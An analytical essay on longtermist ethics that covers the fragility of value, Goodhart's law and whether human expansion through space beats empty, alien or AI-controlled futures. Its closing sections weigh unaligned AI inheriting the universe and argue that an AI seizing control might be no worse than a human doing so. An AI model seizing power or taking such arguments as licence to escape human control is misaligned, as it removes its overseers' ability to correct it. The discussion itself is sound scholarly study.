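Suppose people reflect for as long as they need, escape the traps, and end up with values that are almost right, by the standard of either moral truth or their own ideal reflection. The remaining error, which would do little harm in everyday life, could matter far more once those values determine what happens to billions of galaxies. Depending on the assumptions, the estimated loss ranges from about a tenth of the achievable value to nearly all of it.

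### Where familiar agreement ends

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the problem in his 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that you should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. They have different reasons, but the differences rarely matter while nobody has much power. If each could remake the universe, the utilitarian might turn it into euphoric nervous tissue, and the believer might fill it with hymns of praise. The believer would find the euphoric tissue abominable rather than a decent second best.

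Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite ends of the region. A passenger who has only travelled the shared stretch can't tell which line she is on. One person's values diverge in the same way. She learned the word "good" from cases where pleasure, freedom and fairness mostly went together, so she never had to decide how much she cared about each. In extreme cases she has to decide, and every choice may repel her because it abandons something she always considered part of goodness.

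Even happiness has more than one meaning. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come out happiest. When they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do, and when they ask how meaningful life feels, African countries lead. Yet everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that meaning and positive emotion conflict everywhere, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. The prisoner is a counterexample, since he probably has little meaning or positive emotion. But if the objection is partly right, ordinary life offers even less agreement between the two to build on than Alexander supposes.

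### What a correlation of 0.9 is worth

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015), which inspired Alexander's title, describes a milder effect. Tennis players with fast serves tend to win, but those with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Very few people are extreme in any one trait, so probably none of them is also outstanding in everything else that matters, while the much larger group just below them will include somebody who is.

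To estimate the loss, imagine a million possible futures. People choose the one that scores highest on their own scale of value, but its actual value is its score on the correct scale. Suppose both scores follow the normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The chosen future will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on people's own scale. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of the futures lie within one of the average.) Multiplying by the correlation gives its expected score on the correct scale, 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4. Lewis mistakenly states this rule for the square of the correlation. The best future would have scored about 4.9, so people lose a tenth of what they could have had, and only about six of the million futures would have been better than the one they chose.

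Suppose the correlation is still 0.9, but the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve in which most errors are small and a few are enormous. The chosen future then typically scores around 30 standard deviations above average on people's own scale, but only about 0.1 on the correct scale. Nearly all its apparent value is error, and people would have done much better to pick at random from the top tenth of their list.

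Real value may have heavy tails too. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the winner's high score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If both follow the same heavy-tailed curve as before, and the correlation is still 0.9, the winner is highly valuable about 90 per cent of the time and close to average in value the other 10 per cent.

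These are cases of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on the tails of the distribution of errors in the measure. When the errors are normally distributed, selecting harder keeps helping, though less and less reliably. When the error has much heavier tails than the goal, selecting harder eventually does harm. As a rough rule for such cases, they advise against selecting beyond about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, or beyond the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since the top tenth did well in the example above, but it shows that even a high correlation can leave strong selection unsafe.

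There is some reason to expect moral mistakes to produce heavy-tailed errors, because the harm from a mistake about what matters can grow with the number of things it concerns. For example, someone who wrongly believes that thermostats feel pleasure will do little harm today, but may fill a galaxy with thermostats if he controls one.

All these calculations assume that the size of an error is unrelated to how good the future really is. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post found this implausible. Smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains far more smiling dummies than humans. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption and includes a case where the largest errors occur where real value is lowest, so hard selection drives real value towards zero. Alexander's example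 looks more like this case than the tennis example. Measuring how well two theories agree about everyday choices could not reveal this problem, because everyday choices don't include universes of euphoric tissue.

### One missing value

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future would be worthless if it lost any one of certain dimensions of human value. One of his examples is boredom, though some of Carlsmith's friends disagree because they would accept endless repetition. A more convincing example is a machine that has every human value except concern for conscious experience. It might go on making discoveries until the stars burned out, with nobody there to enjoy them, and most people would agree that such a universe had lost nearly all its value.

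One early reader compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions by some 8,000 features. If its engineers lost them all, they could work out equally good ones from the goal of winning at chess. The reader suggested that our many values might also be means to something simpler, in which case our descendants could recover any they lost. Another reader replied that people care about friendship and beauty for their own sake. If Deep Blue had loved its features and been indifferent to winning, losing them would have been a disaster for it.

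Another objection is that a flawed set of values ruins everything only if someone can impose it everywhere, whereas several competing powers with different flaws would produce a more varied universe. That variety would make the universe less dull, but competition also favours whoever expands fastest, and they might not keep what is valuable.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim mathematically. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, which humans score from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that an AI's scores differ from the human scores in at most a certain share of states. The AI then becomes increasingly able to bring about the states it scores highly. Its values are catastrophic if its growing power always drives the world to the state humans like least.

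Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting one of them, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. An AI could agree about the first three settings but give the crash 1.0, so one wrong score out of four would be enough for disaster. One wrong score is enough however many states there are, provided that humans give none of them a perfect 1. If humans consider some states perfect, catastrophe requires the AI to be wrong about all of those and about a terrible one. With 1,000 states and 50 perfect ones, that means at least 51 wrong scores.

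The theorem proves that a disastrous error exists, not that it is likely. If an error gave a random score to one of the four settings, picked at random, the AI would choose the crash only one time in 40, and the average outcome would be worth 0.825. But random errors are more dangerous when there are many more settings. If there are a million settings, none truly worth more than 0.9, and 1 per cent of them get random scores, about 1,000 will score above 0.9. The AI will choose one of those, however bad it is.

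Cross and colleagues show that an inaccurate set of values can be catastrophic even if it includes everything humans value. In an earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the AI ignored one human value altogether. The philosopher Neth objected that a simplified set of values might include every human value and still be inaccurate.

### A wonderful future that misses most of what was possible

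Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the essay *No Easy Eutopia* for MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. The essay starts from a "common-sense utopia" that would delight most people. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

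They measure value on a scale where human extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, scores at least 0.9, and a "mostly great" one at least 0.5. The numbers represent preferences between gambles, so giving common-sense utopia less than 0.5 means judging it worse than a 50-50 gamble between extinction and a best feasible future.

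Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitive. They defend it by listing things that could go wrong without anybody complaining. If additional happy lives make a future better, a society confined to one solar system might have less than a billionth of the value of one that filled a galaxy. If what matters is conscious experience, rich lives full of effort and friendship may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of bliss may be nearly worthless. People could give digital minds too few rights and run a contented society on their labour, or give them full voting rights and soon find that fast-copying minds had outvoted everything distinctively human.

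In many of these cases no choice is safe, because people who think the cosmos should remain a nature reserve would see settling every star as a catastrophe, while people who think flourishing lives are better than bare rock would see leaving the stars alone as one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also appeal to history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjection of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today, religious conservatives, opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists all see a moral catastrophe in progress, but they disagree about what it is. These examples show that a society can overlook a terrible flaw. They are weaker evidence that a common-sense utopia would do so, because by definition it has already removed many of the flaws of past societies.

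### When flaws multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. If five factors each reach 0.8 of their maximum, the future has 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of the possible value, so two thirds is lost. With ten factors at 0.7, the result is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, so a future could do fairly well in every respect and still lose 97 per cent of the possible value.

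In one example, a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, which vary independently, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one in a thousand reaches 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great, meaning worth at least half that much.

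Some factors plausibly multiply, such as the number of lives and the quality of each life. Consciousness multiplies nearly everything, since nothing else may matter without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of a person who has everything except relief from severe depression, and whose life may be no better than average. But other goods seem to add up. A civilisation with magnificent music keeps the value of that music even if its mathematics is mediocre. If two of the five factors are multiplied by the average of the other three, five scores of 0.8 leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, compared with 0.33 if all five multiply and 0.8 if all five are averaged.

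The result also depends on how finely the factors are divided. Suppose "freedom" scores 0.8 and an analyst splits it into freedom of speech and freedom of movement. If she gives each 0.8, the estimated value of the same future falls from 0.33 to 0.26. She would have to give each about 0.89 to keep the estimate unchanged. A long list of things that could go wrong therefore shows little about the total loss without an estimate of how much value each could remove.

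The assumption that the factors are independent is just as doubtful. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well will probably also think carefully about population ethics. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and 13 per cent of futures are mostly great instead of 1.5 per cent. But some factors may conflict. If the most efficient way to produce happiness is to copy one ideal mind, progress on efficiency reduces diversity, and few futures will score well on both.

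The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its result can't be negative and it leaves out futures worse than extinction. The model supports the claim that a few moderate flaws *could* destroy most of the value, but its figure of 3 per cent is only an illustration. MacAskill himself thinks a surviving humanity should expect less than 10 per cent of the best feasible value, partly because he doubts that people will converge on the right values.

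### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standard, and *easygoing* if a wide range does. To tell the two apart, they consider how the future might go if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1 per cent of those futures would be mostly great by its standard.

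On classical utilitarianism and similar views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter and energy to be much better than nearly all others, so most resources would have to go to something very specific. They mention a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. This is weak evidence about all possible minds, but even a moderate chance that some uses are thousands of times better than others is enough for those uses to account for most of the expected value.

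An upper limit on value makes each additional good thing matter less than the last, but this doesn't solve the problem if the limit applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably enormous and home to many other civilisations, so humanity could change its total value only slightly. Within that small range, each additional good thing would matter almost as much as the last, and a planner would behave as if there were no limit.

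A limit on humanity's own contribution changes more. Suppose that *x* star systems full of good things are worth *x*/(1 + *x*). One star system then achieves half the maximum and nine achieve 90 per cent, so the remaining 10²² or so stars within reach add hardly anything. What happens next depends on how the view counts bad things. Imagine a civilisation that uses 10²² star systems well and one badly:

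| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the limit to goods and bads separately, then subtract | nearly 1 − 1/2 | about 0.5 |
| Subtract bads from goods, then apply the limit | (10²² − 1)/10²² | nearly 1 |

With the separate method, misusing one star in 10²² destroys half the value, so the view is extremely fussy about bad things. Only the joint method gives an easygoing view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that view hard to believe. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, so the total is 0. Adding one happy star system would raise the total to half the maximum, which seems far too much for such a small change.

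Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their technical objections are good, but the number of formulas that philosophers can write down is poor evidence about which is right. Many people are more confident that common-sense utopia would be close to ideal than they are in any formula for adding up goods and bads, and they could reasonably conclude that nobody has found the right formula yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only views on which every pair of futures can be compared, which excludes the view that a universe of music and a universe of mathematics are incomparable.

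### Ways to limit the loss

Bounded views lower the stakes for people who accept them, but they help undecided people only if those people don't give unbounded views far more weight, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare the two. *Better Futures* gives the example of a planner who divides her confidence equally among three views. One is unbounded and gives common-sense utopia 0.0001, while the other two are bounded and each give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly great. This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it should count for more on the unbounded one. If it counts a hundred times as much, the average drops to about 0.016.

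Dividing the universe among several moral theories also protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose five theories are equally likely to be right, and each assigns no value to what would be built under the others. Giving the whole universe to one theory creates a one-in-five chance that all of it is used well, while dividing it equally guarantees that a fifth is. On an unbounded view, both options have the same average value, but division removes the risk of total failure. On the bounded view with *x*/(1 + *x*), division is far better, because a fifth of the stars achieves almost the maximum value.

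Dividing the universe among the theories may also be better than blending them everywhere. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* argues that when the qualities you care about have heavy tails, you may do better with several options that each excel at one thing than with a single compromise. With thin tails, a compromise keeps most of the value. Division is risky when some shares contain things that are terrible by other theories' standards. On a view where one bad star in 10²² halves the value, a divided universe would almost certainly fail. Division also requires rival groups to agree on the shares and keep to them.

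People could also aim less hard at any one target. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed AI systems called quantilizers, which choose from the top tenth of actions, for example, instead of always taking the best one. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs because they doubt that training alone can make an AI's values accurate enough. The equivalent for human plans would be to stay near futures that many theories rate highly, such as common-sense utopia, and avoid exotic ones. This guards well against enormous errors, but anyone who holds an unbounded view will think it gives up nearly all achievable value.

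Finally, someone might argue that the shortfall isn't worth worrying about, because common-sense utopia would be superb for everyone in it and people who never exist don't miss the lives they might have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such a future would be wonderful in absolute terms. But their view implies that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guarantee of many futures like it. They add that hoping for this gamble doesn't entitle anyone to take it, since it may be very wrong to risk other people's lives.

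This reply gives good reason not to risk a flourishing society for the chance of a better one, but it applies only to shortfalls that harm nobody. A society could seem superb to its citizens while the digital minds that worked for them suffered, just as many free people were content in societies that kept slaves. Those minds would have grounds for complaint, unlike people who were never created.

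## Deciding whether spreading human values through space beats the alternatives

Whether people should settle the galaxies depends on what would happen to the galaxies otherwise. They might stay empty, another civilisation might settle them, or AI systems with their own values might take them over. Measuring a future against the best possible one shows how much people could lose, but it doesn't compare that future with these alternatives. A planner could think a human future worse than an empty universe and still prefer it to one run by indifferent AI systems.

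Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, and a human future has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth +10, a 35 per cent chance of being worth 0, and a 5 per cent chance of being terrible, worth −100. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 − 0.05 × 100 = +1. If we move two percentage points from the good outcome to the terrible one, the expected value becomes 0.58 × 10 − 0.07 × 100 = −1.2. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within two points. If terrible futures could be ten times as bad as good ones are good, we can't be sure whether the expected value is positive or negative unless terrible futures are very unlikely.

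### If the galaxies would otherwise stay empty

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), argue that humanity's survival is probably good for the universe. They ultimately judge outcomes by what we would value after reflection, and for most of the argument they assume this is the total welfare of all sentient beings. They concentrate on futures in which humans or their successors settle space, because almost all future lives would be there.

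Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that humanity spreads to other planets much as it is now. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. Animals on factory farms probably have lives that are worse than not existing, and perhaps most small wild animals do too, since they tend to die painful deaths soon after birth. For every human alive today there are about 10,000 other vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these ratios to fall, but animals would probably still outnumber people.

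The total then depends on how much each animal counts. In their model, a settled universe has positive value if they weight animals by the number of neurons, and negative value if they use the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons, so an insect with 100,000 neurons counts for 1/860,000 of a person under the first rule and about 1/930 under the second. On a planet with 100,000 such insects for each person, the insects would together count for 12 per cent as much as the people under the first rule, and more than 100 times as much under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave the result open.

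Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument starts from the premise that future agents will have very powerful technology, so a great deal depends on what those agents want for others. It doesn't assume that the future will resemble the present. The agents' wishes might match our reflected values, have nothing to do with them, or be their exact reverse, so that the agents prize the agony we would want to prevent. A machine that aims only to make paperclips, for example, has wishes unrelated to ours, since it places no value, positive or negative, on happy people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect exact opposition to be rare, because very few of the countless possible goals are the reverse of ours. They also think that most of what people want for others is kind, though the survey on eternal punishment suggests that the exceptions may not be negligible.

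If opposition is rare, the difference between deliberate effort and accident matters. A human body spends about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and very little of that on its most intense experiences. Minds designed for happiness might therefore get vastly more of it from the same resources. Minds designed for agony could be just as efficient, but hardly anyone would want to build them. Good futures would then contain far more good than careless futures contain harm. In the example, this is a reason to lower the probability of the terrible outcome and treat careless futures as only mildly bad. With a 60 per cent chance of +10, a 39 per cent chance of −5 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, the expected value is 6 − 1.95 − 1 = +3.05.

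Carelessness might do more harm than this, however. Future agents may create sentient "tools", such as digital workers or simulated people for experiments, and the tools could greatly outnumber the agents. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that if the agents don't care about the tools' welfare, they are as likely to improve it as to worsen it. One reader objected that indifference to chickens has not worked out so evenly. Farmers crowded the birds together and bred them until their bodies caused them chronic pain, because this made money. Brauner replied that digital tools might still have lives better than nothing, and that we know too little about how anyone will make or use them to expect otherwise. Chickens are only one case, but they suggest that pursuing productivity lowers welfare. A better reply, from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's original article, is that agents could probably prevent most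 of the suffering without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for the tools would prevent a lot of it.

### Which premises the critics reject

In a long critique published in 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni accepted that we should aim at our reflected values and that the distant future matters, but he rejected the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. That assumption implies that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers is worse than one where vast numbers live in unrelieved agony, as long as the second world also has enough people with lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

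DiGiovanni prefers *suffering-focused ethics*, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. On a moderate version, the terrible outcome might count double, which would change the result in the original example from +1 to 6 − 10 = −4. A 60 per cent chance of the good outcome would then outweigh the terrible one only if the terrible one had a probability below 3 per cent. On a strict version, no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering, so the human future is worse than an empty universe whether the probability of the terrible outcome is 5 per cent or one in a billion.

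Critics of the strict version point out that its supporters would have to choose a mediocre world over a near-utopia with the slightest chance of one agonising experience. DiGiovanni answers that people who add up happiness and suffering have a similar problem, because a tiny chance of enough happiness could outweigh certain agony. He is right, but that only makes the two views equally awkward at small probabilities.

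Both sides also explain away their opponents' intuitions. Supporters of adding up welfare say that nobody can grasp how much happiness billions of galaxies could hold. DiGiovanni says that evolution favours creatures and cultures that consider life worth living, whether or not it is. If so, a civilisation's approval of its own expansion, even after reflection, is weaker evidence than it seems that expansion is good. Any civilisation that survives long enough to reflect will descend from people who wanted to go on and multiply.

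Another of his objections doesn't depend on suffering-focused ethics. Many people who care about the long run think a valuable future needs many things together, such as consciousness, variety, friendship and contact with reality, whereas pain alone seems enough to make a future terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka judges a world of only mindless pleasure to be good but not very good, and a world of only intense pain to be terrible. If this is right, people who try to create value will often miss something it requires, while carelessness will produce real suffering. This gives a reason to expect some futures worse than extinction, which the multiplying factors in *No Easy Eutopia* left out. The argument has no force against someone who thinks simple pleasure is as good as simple pain is bad.

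Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect moral concern to keep widening until people abolish or reform factory farming. DiGiovanni replies that in 1921 it would have been badly wrong to predict that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause, because intensive farming was about to spread. Digital minds are even stranger to us than chickens, so people might disregard their suffering too.

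DiGiovanni is also sceptical of the argument that humanity should survive because it might eventually relieve wild animals' suffering, although he considers this one of the better reasons for a suffering-focused planner to want survival. Humans might also spread wildlife, or simulations of it, through space. He supposes a 0.0001 per cent chance that they fill the equivalent of a million Earths, and concludes that survival would bring more expected wild-animal suffering than extinction. But a one-in-a-million chance of a million Earths equals one Earth in expectation, which is what extinction would leave behind. His conclusion follows only if humans also leave some suffering on Earth, or if the new worlds last longer than this one. Both are plausible, but the conclusion still depends on a tiny probability that he has guessed.

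In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) mainly objects that people have considered too few arguments. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new kinds of beings. He lists arguments on both sides, with the best support for and objections to each. The arguments for optimism include that violence and disease have declined, that people usually want good things at least for themselves, and that cooperation tends to benefit those who cooperate. The arguments for pessimism include that the beings most able to suffer may have the least power to protect themselves, and that someone could extort resources by threatening to torture simulated people whom a rival cares about. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people happy, though Anthis notes that this shows only that a wealthy future may be less good than we would expect, not that it will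 be bad.

He then scores the arguments and combines the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total comes out highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. These percentages describe how often different estimates and methods give each result, so they don't mean that the future has a 70 per cent chance of being bad. Many of the arguments also overlap, as Anthis warns, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. His scores are useful mainly because anyone who is confident that the future will be good has to say which arguments he has weighed wrongly.

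Anthis also thinks the expected value of human survival should be highly positive, not just above zero, before we prioritise preventing extinction. That work competes with other ways of improving the future, and he thinks we should sometimes treat a speculative estimate close to zero as zero. His standard is sensible for deciding how to spend money, but a lower one is enough for judging whether survival is good.

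*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* adds ecological damage and people's retributive attitudes to the reasons for doubt. As part of a training exercise, its authors had agreed to argue against the claim before they looked into it, so their arguing against it isn't independent evidence that DiGiovanni and Anthis are right.

A planner can also reach a negative verdict without changing any of the values or probabilities. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that consequentialists may give worse outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. One such rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. In the original example, the worst outcome is −100, with a 95 per cent chance of improving on it by 100 and a 60 per cent chance of gaining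 another 10. The result is −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.6² × 10 = −6.15, compared with an ordinary average of +1. Some of these cautious rules even favour hastening extinction.

DiGiovanni argues firmly against acting on such a conclusion. Trying to bring about extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, undermine cooperation with people who hold other values, and risk a catastrophe that left humanity alive but worse off. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against it. He recommends trying to prevent the worst futures instead, which people can support whether or not they think the average future is good.

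Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point to the side effects of preventing extinction. Measures against pandemics or nuclear war make lesser catastrophes less likely, which matters because the survivors might develop technology recklessly or become less concerned for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that avoiding such catastrophes has half the long-term benefit of avoiding extinction. Many of the same measures promote peace and cooperation between countries. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is good, but says that people who mainly want more of it should promote it directly.

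### If another civilisation would settle the same space

If humans go extinct, another civilisation might settle the galaxies instead. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years it remains habitable, or extraterrestrials could arrive. The gain from human survival is then the value of the human future minus the expected value of the other civilisation's future, which is its value if it settles the space multiplied by the probability that it does so if we don't. If that probability is 50 per cent, the gain is the value of the human future minus half the value of the other civilisation's future.

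| Human future | Other civilisation's future | Gain from human survival |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.8 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = +1.5 |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.6 |
| −1.2 | −3 | −1.2 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.3 |

Someone who is optimistic about humans should care less about human survival if another civilisation that might settle space in our place would do almost as well. If that civilisation were certain to settle it and would be just as good, human survival would add no value beyond preventing the loss of humanity itself and any loss from delay. A pessimist may find human survival the lesser evil if the other civilisation would be worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most alternatives would be worse than humans by our standards, so they expect this comparison to make pessimists considerably more favourable to survival and optimists somewhat less so.

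DiGiovanni calculates that a pessimist should prefer human survival only if the future others would create is more than 1/*p* times as bad as ours, where *p* is the probability that they would settle the space if we didn't. If *p* is 50 per cent, their future must be more than twice as bad, and if it is 10 per cent, more than ten times as bad. He adds that the threshold is slightly higher, because a civilisation that starts millions or billions of years later can't reach as much of the universe.

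Estimates of *p* vary widely. If intelligent life needs a very rare kind of planet, we may have no neighbours. Other models, including one by Robin Hanson, imply that somebody else would probably settle much of the space we could reach. Astronomers may narrow this range by learning how common habitable planets are, or by finding signs of life elsewhere. They would learn much less about another civilisation's values, because they might be able to see from a great distance how it uses its stars, but not how it treats its weakest members.

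Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our reflected values probably depend partly on human brains and human culture, so a human civilisation should come closer to them than a random alien one. This argument makes good sense for an idealising subjectivist, whose standard comes from human attitudes. A moral realist has less reason to favour humans. If careful thinkers of any species can find the moral truth, aliens may find it as well as we do, and if they can't, human reflection isn't reliable either.

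Biologists and historians could help by finding out whether impartial concern for others has arisen repeatedly. If societies tend to develop it once trade and wealth bring strangers together, aliens with economies may develop it too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that some impartial attitudes owe more to the unusual history of particular cultures. If he is right, kind aliens are less likely, but our own descendants are also less certain to stay kind. A species able to cross space has probably learned to cooperate, but perhaps only with its own members. Anthis mentions that such a species might have evolved more like insects or solitary predators than like us.

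Humans aren't obviously kinder than the average spacefaring species would be. They have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and in part to animals, but they have also committed genocides and are more prone to planned aggression than most primates. Ours is the only civilisation we know of that might spread through space.

Humans could also help beings that already exist elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility may outweigh the suffering that human expansion would cause, even for someone who cares mainly about suffering. Their estimate assumes that future agents spend 40 times as many resources on what we would want for others as on the reverse. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most one could justify, partly because many well-meaning agents would increase suffering by creating more life. At that ratio, the conclusion reverses. Neither ratio comes from data, so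 the possibility of helping others favours expansion but can't settle the matter.

### If AI systems would take control

Unlike a virus, an AI that destroyed humanity would probably use the galaxies itself. If valuable alien life could otherwise have settled them, an expanding AI with worthless goals would be worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because it would also keep the aliens out.

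In 2018, Christiano asked when it would be good for an unaligned AI (one that doesn't try to do what its makers want) to inherit the universe. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. Forced to guess, he said that good successors might recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though more thought could change the figure to zero or to over 90 per cent.

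Christiano distinguishes an AI that has valuable experiences from one that wants valuable things to happen. A conscious AI, like a suffering tyrant, could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler. For most of the universe, the AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences, because they determine which other minds will exist. He also distrusts the comparison between AIs and children. An AI might equally resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising something like profit, and engineers could make such an AI seem very sympathetic.

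But he also rejects the view that every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. Most of us would hesitate to harm the people of another planet merely because they were foreign. If we could evolve a civilisation inside a computer, its members might have as good a claim to a future as we do, and we could study how they treated others before handing over control. Christiano adds an argument about trade between distant civilisations. One critic replied that if we chose these beings for their kindness, their values would already resemble ours, so it would be odd to call them unaligned. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", since Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, and a kind AI might not.

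The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether alignment would be much of a moral achievement. If engineers learn to make AI do what people want, he expects people to use it mainly to increase their own consumption, as they use most of their income now. This is a good reason not to assume that an obedient AI will do good. It applies less directly to coherent extrapolated volition, but only if what people would want after reflection is more generous than their present spending.

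In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett adds that many people underrate unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser. He cites a Twitter poll as evidence that this picture is influential. His doubts about the picture itself are reasonable, because developers train AI on human writing and reward it for useful behaviour. He also argues that unaligned AIs might well be conscious, and might care more than humans do about total welfare, since few humans seem strongly motivated by it.

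One critic replied that most valuable lives in the future would exist because somebody created them for their own sake, not as a by-product of economic activity. If so, the most important factor is the share of resources that each ruler devotes to creating such lives. Suppose ordinary activity produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and deliberate effort to create good lives produces 1,000. Humans who devote 1 per cent of their resources to that effort achieve 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 11 units of value per unit of resources. An AI that devotes 0.1 per cent achieves about 2. But an AI that devotes 2 per cent achieves about 21, or about 15 after allowing for a 30 per cent chance that none of the minds it creates can feel anything. Uncertainty about consciousness therefore matters less here than uncertainty about generosity, and there is hardly any evidence of how generous either humans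 or AIs would be with unlimited power.

An AI might also build suffering minds to do its work. Pain guides behaviour in many animals, so it may be an efficient tool, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that, on nearly all moral views, expansion guided by human values would be better than expansion by an AI with arbitrary ones. DiGiovanni, who takes a suffering-focused position, very tentatively disagrees. He thinks an unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would, presumably because it would have less interest in filling space with living things. People with similar ethics can therefore rank humans and AI differently, depending on how useful they think suffering would be to a machine.

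The comparison changes again if the alternative to AI control is control by one person or a small group. In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that a human who used AI to seize the world might be worse than an AI that seized it on its own. In ordinary use, AI assistants were already more patient and less selfish than most people. Evolution often favoured cruelty and selfishness in humans, whereas developers can try not to reward those traits in AI. Carlsmith's question about trusting other humans is more pressing in this case, because the people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity.

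The obvious reply is that AIs that take over aren't a random sample of AIs either. Their makers presumably trained them not to, so a takeover is evidence that the training failed, as Davidson recognised. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90 per cent of AIs and 70 per cent of ambitious leaders have decent values. Given the chance, a decent AI or leader would seize power 1 per cent of the time, a bad leader 10 per cent of the time, and a bad AI 50 per cent of the time. Then 0.9/(0.9 + 5) ≈ 15 per cent of the AIs that seize power are decent, compared with 0.7/(0.7 + 3) ≈ 19 per cent of the leaders who do. The AIs that seize power are therefore slightly less likely to be decent than the leaders who do, even though AIs are more likely to be decent overall. Other numbers could give the opposite result.

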